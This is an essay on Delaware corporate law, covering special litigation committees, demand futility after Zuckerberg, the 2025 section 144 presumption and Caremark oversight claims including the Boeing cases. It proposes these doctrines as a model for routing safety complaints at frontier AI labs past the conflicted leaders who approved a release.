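# Special litigation committees and demand futility as a model for reviewing safety decisions at frontier AI labs

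## What problem does an independent board committee solve?

A special litigation committee (SLC) consists of one or more independent directors who take over a lawsuit against their own company's leaders. The board gives the committee its full power over the claim. The committee investigates, then pursues the claim, settles it or asks the court to end it. The leading decision on these committees is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981). Companies need them because complaints about a company's leaders normally go to those same leaders. Frontier AI labs, which build the most capable AI models, can have the same problem when someone complains that a model is too dangerous to release.

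Fox Corporation is a good example of the company version. In November 2020 the Fox News Channel lost over a third of its audience within days of calling the US presidential election for Joseph Biden. In the following weeks its hosts and guests accused Dominion, a maker of voting machines, of helping to rig the vote. Dominion sued for defamation, and on the morning of the trial in April 2023 Fox settled for $787.5 million. Some of Fox's stockholders argued that the people who let the stories run, above all Rupert Murdoch, should make good that loss. Fox could have sued them itself. But that decision belonged to an eight-member board which Murdoch chaired and on which Murdoch's son Lachlan also sat. Laster (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation*, found reason to doubt that at least four of the eight could judge the matter fairly, and let the stockholders' suit go on. (Laster,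 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, had to take the allegations as true at that stage. The ruling is not a finding that Murdoch did anything wrong.)

Suppose an AI lab has published a safety framework, meaning rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. The chief executive approves the release of a new model. The head of safety, who reports to the chief executive, ran the tests and signed them off. A month later, an engineer complains that the results had already crossed one of the framework's thresholds and that the lab should withdraw the model. Under the lab's ordinary procedure, the complaint goes to safety review, so the head of safety and the chief executive judge their own decision.

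That lab is invented, but leaders at real labs also hold overlapping roles. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, names the chief executive as a director and the president as chair of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the for-profit company, and *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site critical of the lab, counts nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors as also sitting on the for-profit's board. Neither fact shows who controls a release in practice.

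### Boards, officers and stockholders

Stockholders own the company's shares and ordinarily elect its board of directors. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the company's business under the board's direction. The board usually chooses the officers, who are the chief executive and the other senior managers who run the company from day to day. One person can be both a director and an officer, and chief executives very often are both.

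The statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them about matters within the officers' competence. This is sensible, since no board could check everything itself. It also allows a lab's directors to learn about a model's dangers from the executives who want to release it.

Stockholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director, but this helps little when the accused control the votes. The Murdoch family trust owned 43.4% of Fox's voting shares, a stake equal to only 18% of the company's total equity. Under the plan in Anthropic's filing, its founders would control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, although a separate trust would elect most of the board.

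The law of the state where a company incorporates governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, as are nearly 70% of the US companies that went public in 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*, which also promotes the state. The Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, hears disputes between these companies' directors and stockholders, and appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court.

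Anthropic and the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for over a year before declining to object. Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

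### What directors owe the company

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to find out what they need to know before they decide. *Dealing With Stockholder Demand Under Rule 23.1 Regarding a Derivative Action* (2022), a guide for boards by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that directors breach this duty only through gross negligence, not through ordinary mistakes.

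The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own. A director breaches it by voting for a contract in order to enrich a relative, or by acting in bad faith, for instance by knowingly leading the company to break the law, even if the lawbreaking makes money. Laster quotes an earlier decision on this point: "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Officers owe the same two duties.

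In practice, directors almost never pay damages for carelessness. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger without informing themselves properly. H2O's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024) recounts that the legislature responded by letting companies adopt an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. Foster and Wiener's *Delaware Supreme Court's Facebook Decision Restores Deference Given to Boards* (2021) calls the adoption of these clauses by public Delaware companies "near-universal". Under the Delaware Code, no clause can excuse disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit. A clause can now cover officers as well, but not in suits brought on the company's behalf.

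Suppose the invented lab's outside directors approved the release after skimming a two-page summary, honestly believing that all was well. Under the usual clause, they would owe no damages even if a court found them grossly negligent. The chief executive, acting as an officer, could still owe damages for the same carelessness if a stockholder sued on the company's behalf. A director who voted for release knowing that the model had failed its tests might be found to have acted in bad faith, and no clause can protect a director from damages for that.

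Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. Unless a complainant rebuts that presumption, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. The usual reasoning is that judges are no better than boards at weighing business risks, and that directors who were personally liable for every loss would avoid worthwhile risks. Releasing a model is a business risk, so courts will normally not hold directors liable for an honest and informed release that turns out badly. The rule does not protect a decision to break the law.

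The rule does protect a decision not to sue. If a stockholder asks the board to bring a claim and the board refuses, courts review the refusal under the same rule, as Faegre Drinker explains, and the stockholder must show that the refusal was wrongful. That much deference makes sense only if the directors who refused were in a position to judge.

### Whose claim it is

If Murdoch's decisions cost Fox $787.5 million, the loss is Fox's, and its stockholders lose only because their shares are worth less. Delaware courts therefore treat the right to sue over the loss as the company's property, like a building or a debt owed to it, and the board decides what to do with company property.

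In *Tooley* (2004), included in H2O's open legal casebook *Stockholder Litigation*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that whether a suit is direct or derivative depends only on who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. If the stockholders themselves were harmed and would receive the recovery, as when the board denied them a vote they were entitled to, the suit is direct and they control it. If the company was harmed, the suit is derivative. A stockholder brings it on the company's behalf, usually against directors or officers, and any money recovered goes to the company.

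Courts created the derivative suit because directors and officers "may not hold themselves accountable" for their own wrongdoing, as the Court of Chancery put it in *Agostino v. Hicks* (2004). A stockholder needs only one share to bring such a suit, but must have held it when the wrong took place.

Shareholders also stand to gain very little. Someone who owned a millionth of Fox would be about $790 better off, before costs, if the company recovered the whole settlement, and hardly anyone would spend years in court for that. The lawyers have the real financial incentive to bring these cases, because they earn a fee if the case succeeds or settles.

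### Buried claims and strike suits

Insiders can block good claims if the board controls all of them. But if any stockholder who files can take control, outsiders can bring bad claims, known as strike suits, in the hope that the company will pay to avoid the cost and distraction. The judges in *Zapata* worried about both. A stockholder had sued in 1975, and four years later the board added two outside directors and created a committee, which asked for the case to be dismissed. The court reasoned that derivative suits would lose most of their force as a check on boards if companies could always end them this way, but that one stockholder might tie up an entire company if they never could.

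People disagree about how serious the strike suit problem is. Foster and Wiener, who defend companies and their directors, write of claims "cooked up by plaintiffs' lawyers". They value the safeguard of the demand requirement, the rule that a stockholder must normally ask the board to act before suing. *Suing in the Right of the Corporation*, an older law review article, cites commentators who doubted the evidence for the danger, and quotes a description of the strike suit as perhaps just "an over-the-hill dragon". Those commentators worried more that directors could now veto claims against themselves. A procedure has to handle both strike suits and legitimate claims, because nobody can be sure which kind a complaint is when it is filed.

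At an AI lab, executives with a launch date have an obvious reason to bury a valid safety complaint. Someone who files a groundless one might want to hold up another team's product or reopen an argument about strategy that they had lost, and would probably not be seeking a settlement. A groundless complaint that delays a release by two weeks costs the lab revenue, perhaps a great deal, but burying a valid one could do much greater damage to people who have no stake in the lab. That seems like a reason to lean further towards hearing complaints than Delaware does, though not to let every complainant stop a release.

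Delaware's compromise is to keep the decision about a claim within the company but give it to a committee that excludes the accused directors. In *Zapata*, the court held that a board keeps its power over a claim even when most of its members have a conflict of interest, describing the problem as "member disqualification, not the absence of power in the board". The Delaware Code allows the board to delegate its powers to a committee of as few as one director.

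A case that goes the whole way passes through these steps:

1. **Demand.** The stockholder asks the board to bring the claim, unless asking would be futile.
2. **Futility.** A stockholder who sues without asking must explain why at least half the board could not judge the request impartially.
3. **Motion to dismiss.** The defendants argue that the explanation fails, and the judge decides whether the suit can proceed.
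4. **Committee.** If it can, the board may appoint an SLC to investigate and take over the claim.
5. **Court review.** If the committee wants to end the suit, the judge examines the committee's work and may also apply the court's own judgment.

The Fox ruling of December 2024 belongs to the third step.

### How a safety complaint differs

Here, a safety complaint is an allegation that a lab's leaders deployed a model, or kept it running, in breach of the lab's safety framework or at an unacceptable risk. Delaware developed its procedure for a different kind of complaint, and anyone adapting it has to account for three differences.

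A derivative suit is about the company's loss, but the harm may fall on outsiders. Dominion's injury came into the Fox case only because Fox had to pay for it. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer, but the lab may have lost nothing that a stockholder could sue to recover unless it has to pay for the harm or its business suffers. PBC status helps a little, because the directors must at least weigh the interests of the people the company affects, but how much it helps is unclear. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's structure gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

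The harm may also lie in the future. Fox's stockholders could state the Dominion loss to the nearest hundred thousand dollars, but an engineer who objects to a model that is still running has test results and a forecast, and wants the lab to act before any loss occurs. Damages are a poor remedy for that, and litigation is too slow. Fox News aired the disputed stories between November 2020 and January 2021, and almost four years later Laster was deciding only whether the stockholders had the right to sue. By then a lab might have retired the model and released several more.

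Finally, no judge ordinarily reviews how a lab handles a safety complaint. An SLC knows it will have to defend its independence and its investigation in court, against an opponent who can obtain documents. The *Zapata* judges did not think good intentions inside the company were enough, and wanted "the fresh view of a judicial outsider". Labs do have internal bodies with real authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware attorney general's statement. In one respect that is more power than an SLC has, since an SLC controls only the lawsuit. But if such a committee looks into an engineer's complaint and decides to do nothing, the engineer ordinarily cannot challenge in court how it reached that decision.

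## When can a complainant go around the board?

A stockholder who wants to sue on a Delaware company's behalf has to satisfy Court of Chancery Rule 23.1. The complaint must "state with particularity" any effort the stockholder made to get the board to act, and why that effort failed or why the stockholder made none. So before filing, the stockholder has to choose between demanding that the board act and arguing that a demand would be futile.

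### Asking first, or explaining why not

Making a demand on the board is usually riskier for a stockholder than suing without one. The board may give the stockholder permission to sue, or it may take no position, which Laster treats as implicit permission. If the board refuses, the business judgment rule protects the refusal. Under Delaware case law, a stockholder who makes a demand also concedes that the board was fit to answer it, and so can no longer argue that asking was futile. After a refusal, the stockholder can still argue that the board handled the request badly, for instance by not looking into it in good faith. Many plaintiffs therefore skip the demand.

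A stockholder who pleads futility needs specific facts. An allegation that the directors are beholden to the chief executive fails without details of who owes what to whom. But the stockholder doesn't have to prove anything yet. The judge accepts the specific allegations as true, and if the facts reasonably support two readings, the judge must adopt the stockholder's. In the Fox case, the head of Fox News had written to Rupert Murdoch two days after the network called the election: "Pivot but keep the audience who loves and trusts us". The message could mean several things, but Laster had to read it as a suggestion to play down the Dominion stories while still airing them.

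Stockholders often get such facts by inspecting the company's records before they sue, as Fox's did. Delaware narrowed the right to inspect records in 2025. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) lists what a stockholder can now ordinarily see, including board minutes and the questionnaires directors fill in about their independence. To get emails, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" by clear and convincing evidence. A stockholder in an AI lab might therefore learn that the board discussed a model's test results for ten minutes, but not see the messages in which engineers argued about them.

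### From *Aronson* to *Zuckerberg*

From 1993 until 2021, Delaware had two tests for futility. Under *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), a court excused demand if the specific facts raised a reasonable doubt that the directors were disinterested and independent, or that the challenged decision was a valid business judgment. This test applied when the board that would receive the demand had also made the decision. *Rales v. Blasband* (1993) covered the other cases, in which the court asked only whether a majority of the board could have considered a demand impartially on the day the complaint was filed.

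The two tests were hard to apply when a board had partly changed, as Facebook's had. In 2016 its directors approved a share plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock while keeping voting control. Stockholders sued, and Facebook withdrew the plan shortly before trial. The episode cost the company more than $88 million in legal fees. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover the money, without first making a demand on the board. Only six of the nine directors at that time had been on the board for the vote, and one of those six had abstained. Read literally, *Aronson* gave a judge no guidance about the director who abstained or the three who had joined since the vote.

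The Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) replaced both tests with one that Laster had used in the court below. Courts now ask three questions about each director:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

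A director is conflicted if the answer to any of these questions is yes. If at least half the board is conflicted, demand is futile and the stockholder may sue. The threshold is half because a board acts by majority, so a majority of directors must be able to judge the claim fairly. Fox's board had eight directors and four were conflicted, so the remaining four were not a majority. Rupert Murdoch faced likely liability, Lachlan Murdoch could hardly decide impartially whether to sue his father, and two more directors had long personal and business ties to Rupert.

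Facebook had nine directors, so the pension fund had to show that five were not impartial. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three of them on appeal, and the fund conceded that two others were impartial. The fund therefore had to disqualify two of the remaining four, and it failed. Reed Hastings's company, Netflix, bought advertising from Facebook, but the complaint did not allege that the purchases mattered much to Netflix. The complaint also alleged that Peter Thiel's investment firm got "good deal flow" from the Facebook connection, but it did not name any deals.

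Courts look at the board in office when the stockholder sues, which may not be the board that made the decision. They assess futility separately for each claim, but once demand is futile for one claim, the stockholder can add others that arise from the same facts.

### Why carelessness is not enough

The pension fund had also argued that Facebook's directors approved the plan without informing themselves properly. Under *Aronson* that might have been enough to excuse demand. The Delaware Supreme Court held that carelessness alone no longer excuses demand if the company's charter has an exculpation clause.

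When the court decided *Aronson*, directors who had been grossly negligent could lose their own money, so it was fair to doubt that they would authorise a suit that put it at risk. Exculpation clauses removed that threat. Since a 2015 decision, *Cornerstone*, a director protected by such a clause can also get out of a damages suit at the start if the complaint alleges nothing worse than carelessness. The court reasoned that a director who has nothing to fear from a suit can judge whether it should go ahead.

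The court also treated the board's fitness to decide and the strength of the claim as separate questions. An impartial board might sensibly decline to bring a claim that would probably win, because suing takes time and money. A strong claim is therefore not by itself a reason to take the decision away from the board.

This is hard on complainants. The lab directors in the earlier example skimmed a two-page summary before approving a release. If a stockholder wants the company to sue the chief executive for the same carelessness, those directors still decide whether to bring the claim. They would owe no damages themselves, but a trial would make their two-page summary public. The court recognised that scrutiny and damage to reputation can affect a director's judgment, but it treated *Cornerstone* as having dealt with the problem. That seems right when the directors are the defendants, but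 less convincing when someone else is.

### The 2025 presumption of independence

In March 2025 Delaware made it harder still to show that a director is conflicted. Its legislature rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute, which covers transactions where directors, officers or controlling stockholders have a personal stake. Horvath, Siegel and Wang write in *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* that legislators were responding to complaints that Delaware law had become unpredictable and to reports that large companies were thinking of leaving the state. Most of the new section consists of safe harbours, which are steps a company can follow to protect a conflicted transaction from challenge.

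The relevant part for futility is paragraph (d)(2), which applies to companies with shares on a national stock exchange. If the board has determined that a director meets the exchange's criteria for independence, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any "act or transaction" to which the director is not a party. Under the Delaware Code, this presumption is "heightened", and a plaintiff can rebut it only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the act or transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does.

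The board itself makes the determination that triggers the presumption. The exchange's criteria measure a director's independence from the company, or from a controlling stockholder if there is one. They don't measure independence from a chief executive who controls few votes, even though that relationship is often the one in dispute.

Opponents challenged the law almost at once. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* describes the two questions that reached the Delaware Supreme Court in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*: whether the safe harbours unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to do equity, and whether the law could extinguish claims that had already arisen. The court upheld the law on both in February 2026. Neither question concerned how to read paragraph (d)(2) or whether it affected demand.

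Lori Will of the Court of Chancery was the first judge to take that up, in *Ayers v. Foley* (Will, 2026). The suit challenged $50 million in stock that board committees at Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had granted to its founder and chairman, William Foley. The plaintiff had to show that at least six of the eleven directors could not consider a demand impartially. Foley was plainly conflicted, and the plaintiff conceded that five others were independent, so the plaintiff had to disqualify all five remaining directors. Will held that the new presumption applied and that the plaintiff had not rebutted it for three of them, so she did not need to consider the other two.

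Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* lists the ties that fell short. The directors sat on other boards connected with Foley, had collected fees from them for a decade, and held minority stakes alongside him in sports teams, including the Vegas Golden Knights. Will interpreted "substantial" as a matter of quality, so a plaintiff can't meet the standard by piling up trivial connections. It is hard to tell how much difference the presumption made, because the Facebook plaintiffs had lost on fairly similar ties in 2021, under the older and easier standard.

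A second claim in the same suit, over the directors' decision to raise their own pay, had the opposite result. The defendants did not dispute that demand was futile for that claim.

Will relied mostly on the statute's text in applying the presumption at the futility stage. Other parts of section 144 are expressly limited to the section itself or to certain paragraphs, and (d)(2) has no such limit. She added that without the presumption, a plaintiff could face a lighter burden on futility than on an ordinary motion to dismiss. Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness*, quotes the law professor Ann Lipton on both sides. Lipton notes that the section never refers to Rule 23.1 and uses different vocabulary from the futility cases. But she also thinks two definitions of independence would be awkward, since a decision not to sue is itself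 a board decision that a conflict might taint. *Ayers* is a trial court ruling, so the Delaware Supreme Court could still read (d)(2) more narrowly.

It is unsettled whether the presumption applies to oversight claims, which allege that directors ignored a central risk in bad faith. *Ayers* concerned a stock grant, which is an act. An oversight complaint is usually about directors who did nothing, and "act or transaction" is an odd description of inaction. However, Will read the paragraph broadly. If the relevant act is the decision whether to sue, as Lipton's second point might suggest, almost any claim would fall within the paragraph.

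Whether the presumption applies probably matters less for directors accused of ignoring the risk, because facts specific enough to suggest bad faith ought to count as substantial anyway. In one such suit, described in a Delaware Supreme Court order (2025), a Regions Bank stockholder sought to recover $191 million from the people allegedly behind illegal overdraft practices. The Court of Chancery excused demand because most of the board faced likely liability for ignoring warnings. The presumption matters more for an outside director who did nothing wrong but is close to the chief executive. If it applies, that director will usually count as independent.

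### Counting a nine-member board

Take an invented lab, incorporated in Delaware, whose shares are not yet listed. Its board consists of the chief executive, two other founders, an investor, an executive from the lab's cloud supplier and four outsiders. The chief executive assured a regulator in writing that a new model had passed a legally required safety test, knowing that it had failed. The model then caused serious harm, and fines and settlements cost the lab $300 million. A stockholder sues to make the chief executive repay it, makes no demand, and pleads these facts:

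| Director | Facts in the complaint | Conflicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Signed the false letter | Yes: likely liability |
| First founder, now president | Saw the failed test and helped draft the letter | Yes: likely liability |
| Second founder, now head of research | Reports to the chief executive, who sets the founder's pay | Yes: dependence |
| Cloud supplier's executive | The lab provides a quarter of the supplier's revenue, and the chief executive awards the contract | Yes: dependence |
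| Investor | Backed the lab early and is a friend of the chief executive | No |
| Four outsiders | Receive ordinary directors' fees | No |

Four of the nine directors cannot judge the claim impartially. The stockholder needs to show this for at least half the board, which means five directors, so the judge dismisses the suit. The claim against the chief executive may be excellent, but the board still decides whether to pursue it because five of its members can judge it impartially.

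Now suppose the investor is raising a new fund, and the complaint shows that the chief executive has promised 40% of the money. Voting to sue would put the fund at risk. A court would very likely find that the investor isn't independent of the chief executive, which would bring the count to five and let the suit proceed, even though the letter, the model and the harm are the same as before.

The result could change back just as easily. If the lab had added two more unconnected outsiders to its board before the stockholder sued, five of the eleven directors would be conflicted, one short of the six required. Or if the supplier got 1% of its revenue from the lab instead of 25%, its executive would look much more like Hastings.

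If the lab listed its shares, the new presumption would not cover the chief executive or the other two founders, who work for the company and so fail the exchange's independence criteria. It would not cover the supplier's executive either, because under New York Stock Exchange rules a director is not independent if employed by a business that gets more than 2% of its revenue from the company (or more than $1 million, if that is greater). The presumption would protect the investor and the outsiders, and a plaintiff needs one of them to raise the number of conflicted directors from four to five. A promise of 40% of a fund would probably still be substantial enough to overcome the presumption, but judging from *Ayers*, a few shared investments would not.

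### States that always require a demand

More than twenty states, including Texas, don't let a stockholder plead futility. Many of them follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislation. Under the Act, a stockholder must send the company a written demand and wait 90 days before suing, unless the company rejects the demand sooner or waiting would irreparably injure the company.

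This avoids a long dispute at the outset over the directors' friendships. Their conflicts matter later, if the company rejects the demand and asks a court to dismiss the suit. The Model Act then puts the burden of proof on the stockholder if a majority of the board was independent, and on the company if it was not. A stockholder concedes nothing by making the demand. But the requirement can delay every claim by up to three months, even when the board's answer is obvious in advance.

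### A rule for when a complaint leaves the chain

The useful part of demand futility for safety review is a rule, set in advance, for when a complaint must go to someone other than the people who normally handle it. A lab could adopt such a rule without any litigation. It would ask whether each person who would decide a safety complaint gains personally from the release (for instance, through a bonus tied to the launch date), made or approved the disputed decision, or depends on someone who did. If the answer is yes for at least half of them, the complaint would go to someone else.

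If a lab's head of safety and chief executive would be judging their own release, neither is qualified to review the complaint, and the complainant can go around them immediately. Nobody has to accuse either of them of bad faith, and an engineer could largely work out whether they are disqualified from an organisation chart.

Parts of Delaware's version would transfer badly. Under the second question, a lab should probably count anyone who approved the decision as conflicted, whether or not that person could owe damages. People defend their own decisions even when no money is at stake, and careless approvals are among the most likely subjects of a safety complaint. A complainant also should not lose the right to object to the reviewers by going to them first. Most workplaces expect an engineer to raise a concern with a manager first, and under a rule like Delaware's, doing so would concede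 that the manager was fit to judge it. The Model Act is the better guide here, although its 90-day wait is far too long when a model is already running. A lab could give the normal reviewers a few days, or no time if the complaint alleges that serious harm is imminent.

Counting conflicted reviewers is also a crude way to measure influence. A conflicted chief executive on a panel of five has only one vote, but the other four may expect to go on working for that person. If they do, the third question should identify them as conflicted too, provided someone asks it honestly. A lab could instead remove every conflicted reviewer from the decision and use the count only to decide whether enough people remain.

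A looser rule will let through more complaints that have no basis, since almost any complaint about a release names someone senior who approved it. Delaware law keeps these out by requiring particular facts. That requirement would suit a lab fairly well, because an engineer who has seen the test results can usually say which result crossed which threshold in the safety framework, and on what date. Someone outside the lab often can't, so requiring the same detail from outsiders would mostly shut them out.

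## What must a complaint about an ignored safety risk prove?

An engineer can show that something went wrong at the lab by identifying which result crossed which threshold. To hold the directors liable, a stockholder must also show what they knew and that they acted in bad faith. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after *In re Caremark* (1996), a Court of Chancery decision about a healthcare company. It alleges that directors or officers, in bad faith, failed to set up oversight of a central risk or ignored clear warnings.

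In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described both versions. In the first, directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In the second, they had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Stockholders usually try to show the second by pointing to red flags, meaning warnings so clear that doing nothing looks deliberate. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job, so gross negligence is not enough.

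Bad faith is hard to plead, but exculpation clauses don't protect directors from liability for it. If a complaint adequately alleges bad faith by at least half the board, demand is also futile. The same allegations therefore determine both how strong the claim is and whether the board or the shareholder controls it.

A 2023 decision about McDonald's held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. At a lab, those officers would probably include the head of safety.

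### Blue Bell and the first Boeing case

For two decades courts dismissed almost all Caremark claims at the start. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder of Blue Bell Creameries got past that stage. The company made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and it had to recall everything it sold, stop production and lay off more than a third of its workers. Managers had received positive tests for listeria well before the recall, but the board's minutes contained no evidence that the directors had heard about them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report on it.

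Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that its managers told the board about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product and the directors had to make a good faith effort to stay informed about it. The court decided only that the stockholder had alleged enough to continue, not that anyone had acted in bad faith.

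Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2021, the Court of Chancery let stockholders pursue both versions of their claim against Boeing's directors, that they had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and that they had ignored warning signs. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and employees had no channel for raising safety concerns with the directors. After the first crash, the board allegedly treated the matter largely as a public relations problem while the aircraft kept flying.

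The parties settled two months later. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair and to have at least three directors with relevant safety or engineering expertise. It also created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors to oversee aircraft safety. These reforms largely corrected the failures alleged in the complaint and later became the directors' best defence.

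### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. Boeing's workers removed the four bolts that secured the plug so they could reach the rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. The workers didn't record that they had removed them, and they closed the plug without a quality inspection.

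The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then audited production and identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement that resolved a criminal charge over the earlier crashes. Three public pension systems brought a derivative suit against directors and officers, arguing that the board had seen dozens of red flags.

Unlike Blue Bell's board, the board that the pension systems described discussed safety at every meeting, in its case the safety of aircraft. Its Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about every six weeks, including emergency meetings after the accident. The committee received risk registers, reports of incidents in service, updates on the employee reporting system and figures on rework (repairs to earlier defects). The stockholders assembled 95 pages of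 alleged warnings from these papers.

Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. The opinion rejects the alleged red flags for several reasons:

| What the board's papers reported | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| An inexperienced workforce, defective parts from Spirit, work done out of sequence | These were business risks, not signs of lawbreaking |
| Letters of investigation and formal actions from the FAA | The complaint did not show that the directors knew what the letters were about |
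| Workers wrongly certifying ("stamping") production steps as complete | Management was working on the problem and did not tell the board that it needed to act |
| Debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, alleged interference with safety inspectors | The complaint did not connect these to the door plug |

The FAA letters came closest to the cause of the accident. Boeing's later plea agreement mentioned FAA actions going back to 2019 over the company's policy on removing parts, and the workers who took out the bolts left no record of doing so. But as far as the complaint showed, the board's compliance reports mentioned letters without explaining their subject, and Zurn would not infer that the directors knew it. On this reasoning, a director who asks what a regulator's letter is about and then does too little faces more legal risk than one who never asks. Deliberately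 avoiding the answer could itself be bad faith, but a stockholder would need facts showing that it was deliberate.

The stamping reports are harder to explain away. In them, management told the directors that violations of a legal requirement had held steady from 2021 to 2023, and that the company's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Management also reported new training, root cause analysis and simpler instructions. Zurn therefore treated stamping as a continuing risk that management was addressing, even though two years of work had not reduced the violations.

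The stockholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. They relied on a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money. But the stockholders did not allege that Boeing's targets themselves broke the law. Their complaint also showed that Boeing sometimes delayed its targets, as when it moved its goal of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023.

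Boeing's directors were fit to consider a demand because they faced no substantial likelihood of liability, so they also kept control of the claims against Boeing's officers. Zurn dismissed those claims without separately asking whether any officer had acted in bad faith.

### Business risk and legal risk

Much of the opinion rests on a distinction Delaware judges have drawn for years. Directors may take business risks, even large ones that turn out badly, but may not knowingly cause the company to break the law. Zurn quotes an earlier decision: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A statute or regulation gives directors and judges a definite standard to apply, which a business risk does not. In another decision the opinion cites, the judge observed that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business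 risk, though the judge thought an extreme exception was conceivable.

The closest precedent for an AI lab is a suit in which stockholders of SolarWinds, a software company, accused its directors of failing to oversee cybersecurity. Hackers had compromised the company's update mechanism and used it to get into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Despite the harm, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because the complaint did not plead specific facts showing bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* concludes from the case that stockholders do better when they base a claim on a safety or compliance obligation than on a business risk.

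The two are harder to separate than the slogan suggests, as stamping shows. The law requires accurate records, and Boeing's board knew the company was falling short. But a manufacturer with over 150,000 employees is probably always violating some rule, and courts protect an honest decision about how to fix a violation as a business judgment. Directors lose that protection if they choose to let the violation continue.

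Yim, Cohen and Weiden's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes a 2025 ruling that took a much less forgiving view of delay, in a case about Regions Bank's illegal overdraft practices. The board knew about the problem and was working on it, but took a year and a half to end the practices, allegedly while it looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court held that this supported an inference of bad faith. It also accepted a former executive's whistleblower complaint as a red flag, and held that several weaker warnings could together amount to one.

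### Do more reports protect the board?

After the Boeing ruling, a board that receives many safety reports is better protected than one that receives few, whether or not it acts well on them. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn agreed, and warned in the opinion against turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

Corporate lawyers have mostly welcomed this. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing and its directors, argue in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that reports of a problem under repair may show that oversight is working. They advise boards to keep records of their investigations and follow-up, since such records can win a case at the futility stage. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*,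 Larkin, Bookout and Bannon see the court taking a traditional approach to bad faith, which remains hard to plead even after a highly publicized accident.

The strongest argument on this side is that if stockholders could use every frank report against the directors, directors would want fewer or blander reports, and would be less likely to hear about another problem like the missing bolts.

Yim and colleagues are more critical, though they also advise companies and do not call the ruling wrong. They read it as a retreat from recent cases that had allowed more Caremark claims to proceed. They say the court took a narrow view of red flags and credited the board for paying attention to safety even where its efforts had not led to meaningful improvement. They also point to facts that helped Boeing: the board had spent years overhauling safety, had not deliberately chosen to delay compliance,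 and faced a claim over an accident that caused only minor injuries.

Formal oversight procedures don't always protect directors. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the audit committee of the vehicle maker Kandi Technologies had received auditors' warnings for years and failed to act. Stanford Law School cites the case as rejecting the idea that the "trappings of oversight" are a safe harbour. Still, Boeing's committee was expert and busy, and a stockholder would now find it very difficult to prove that such a committee acted in bad faith.

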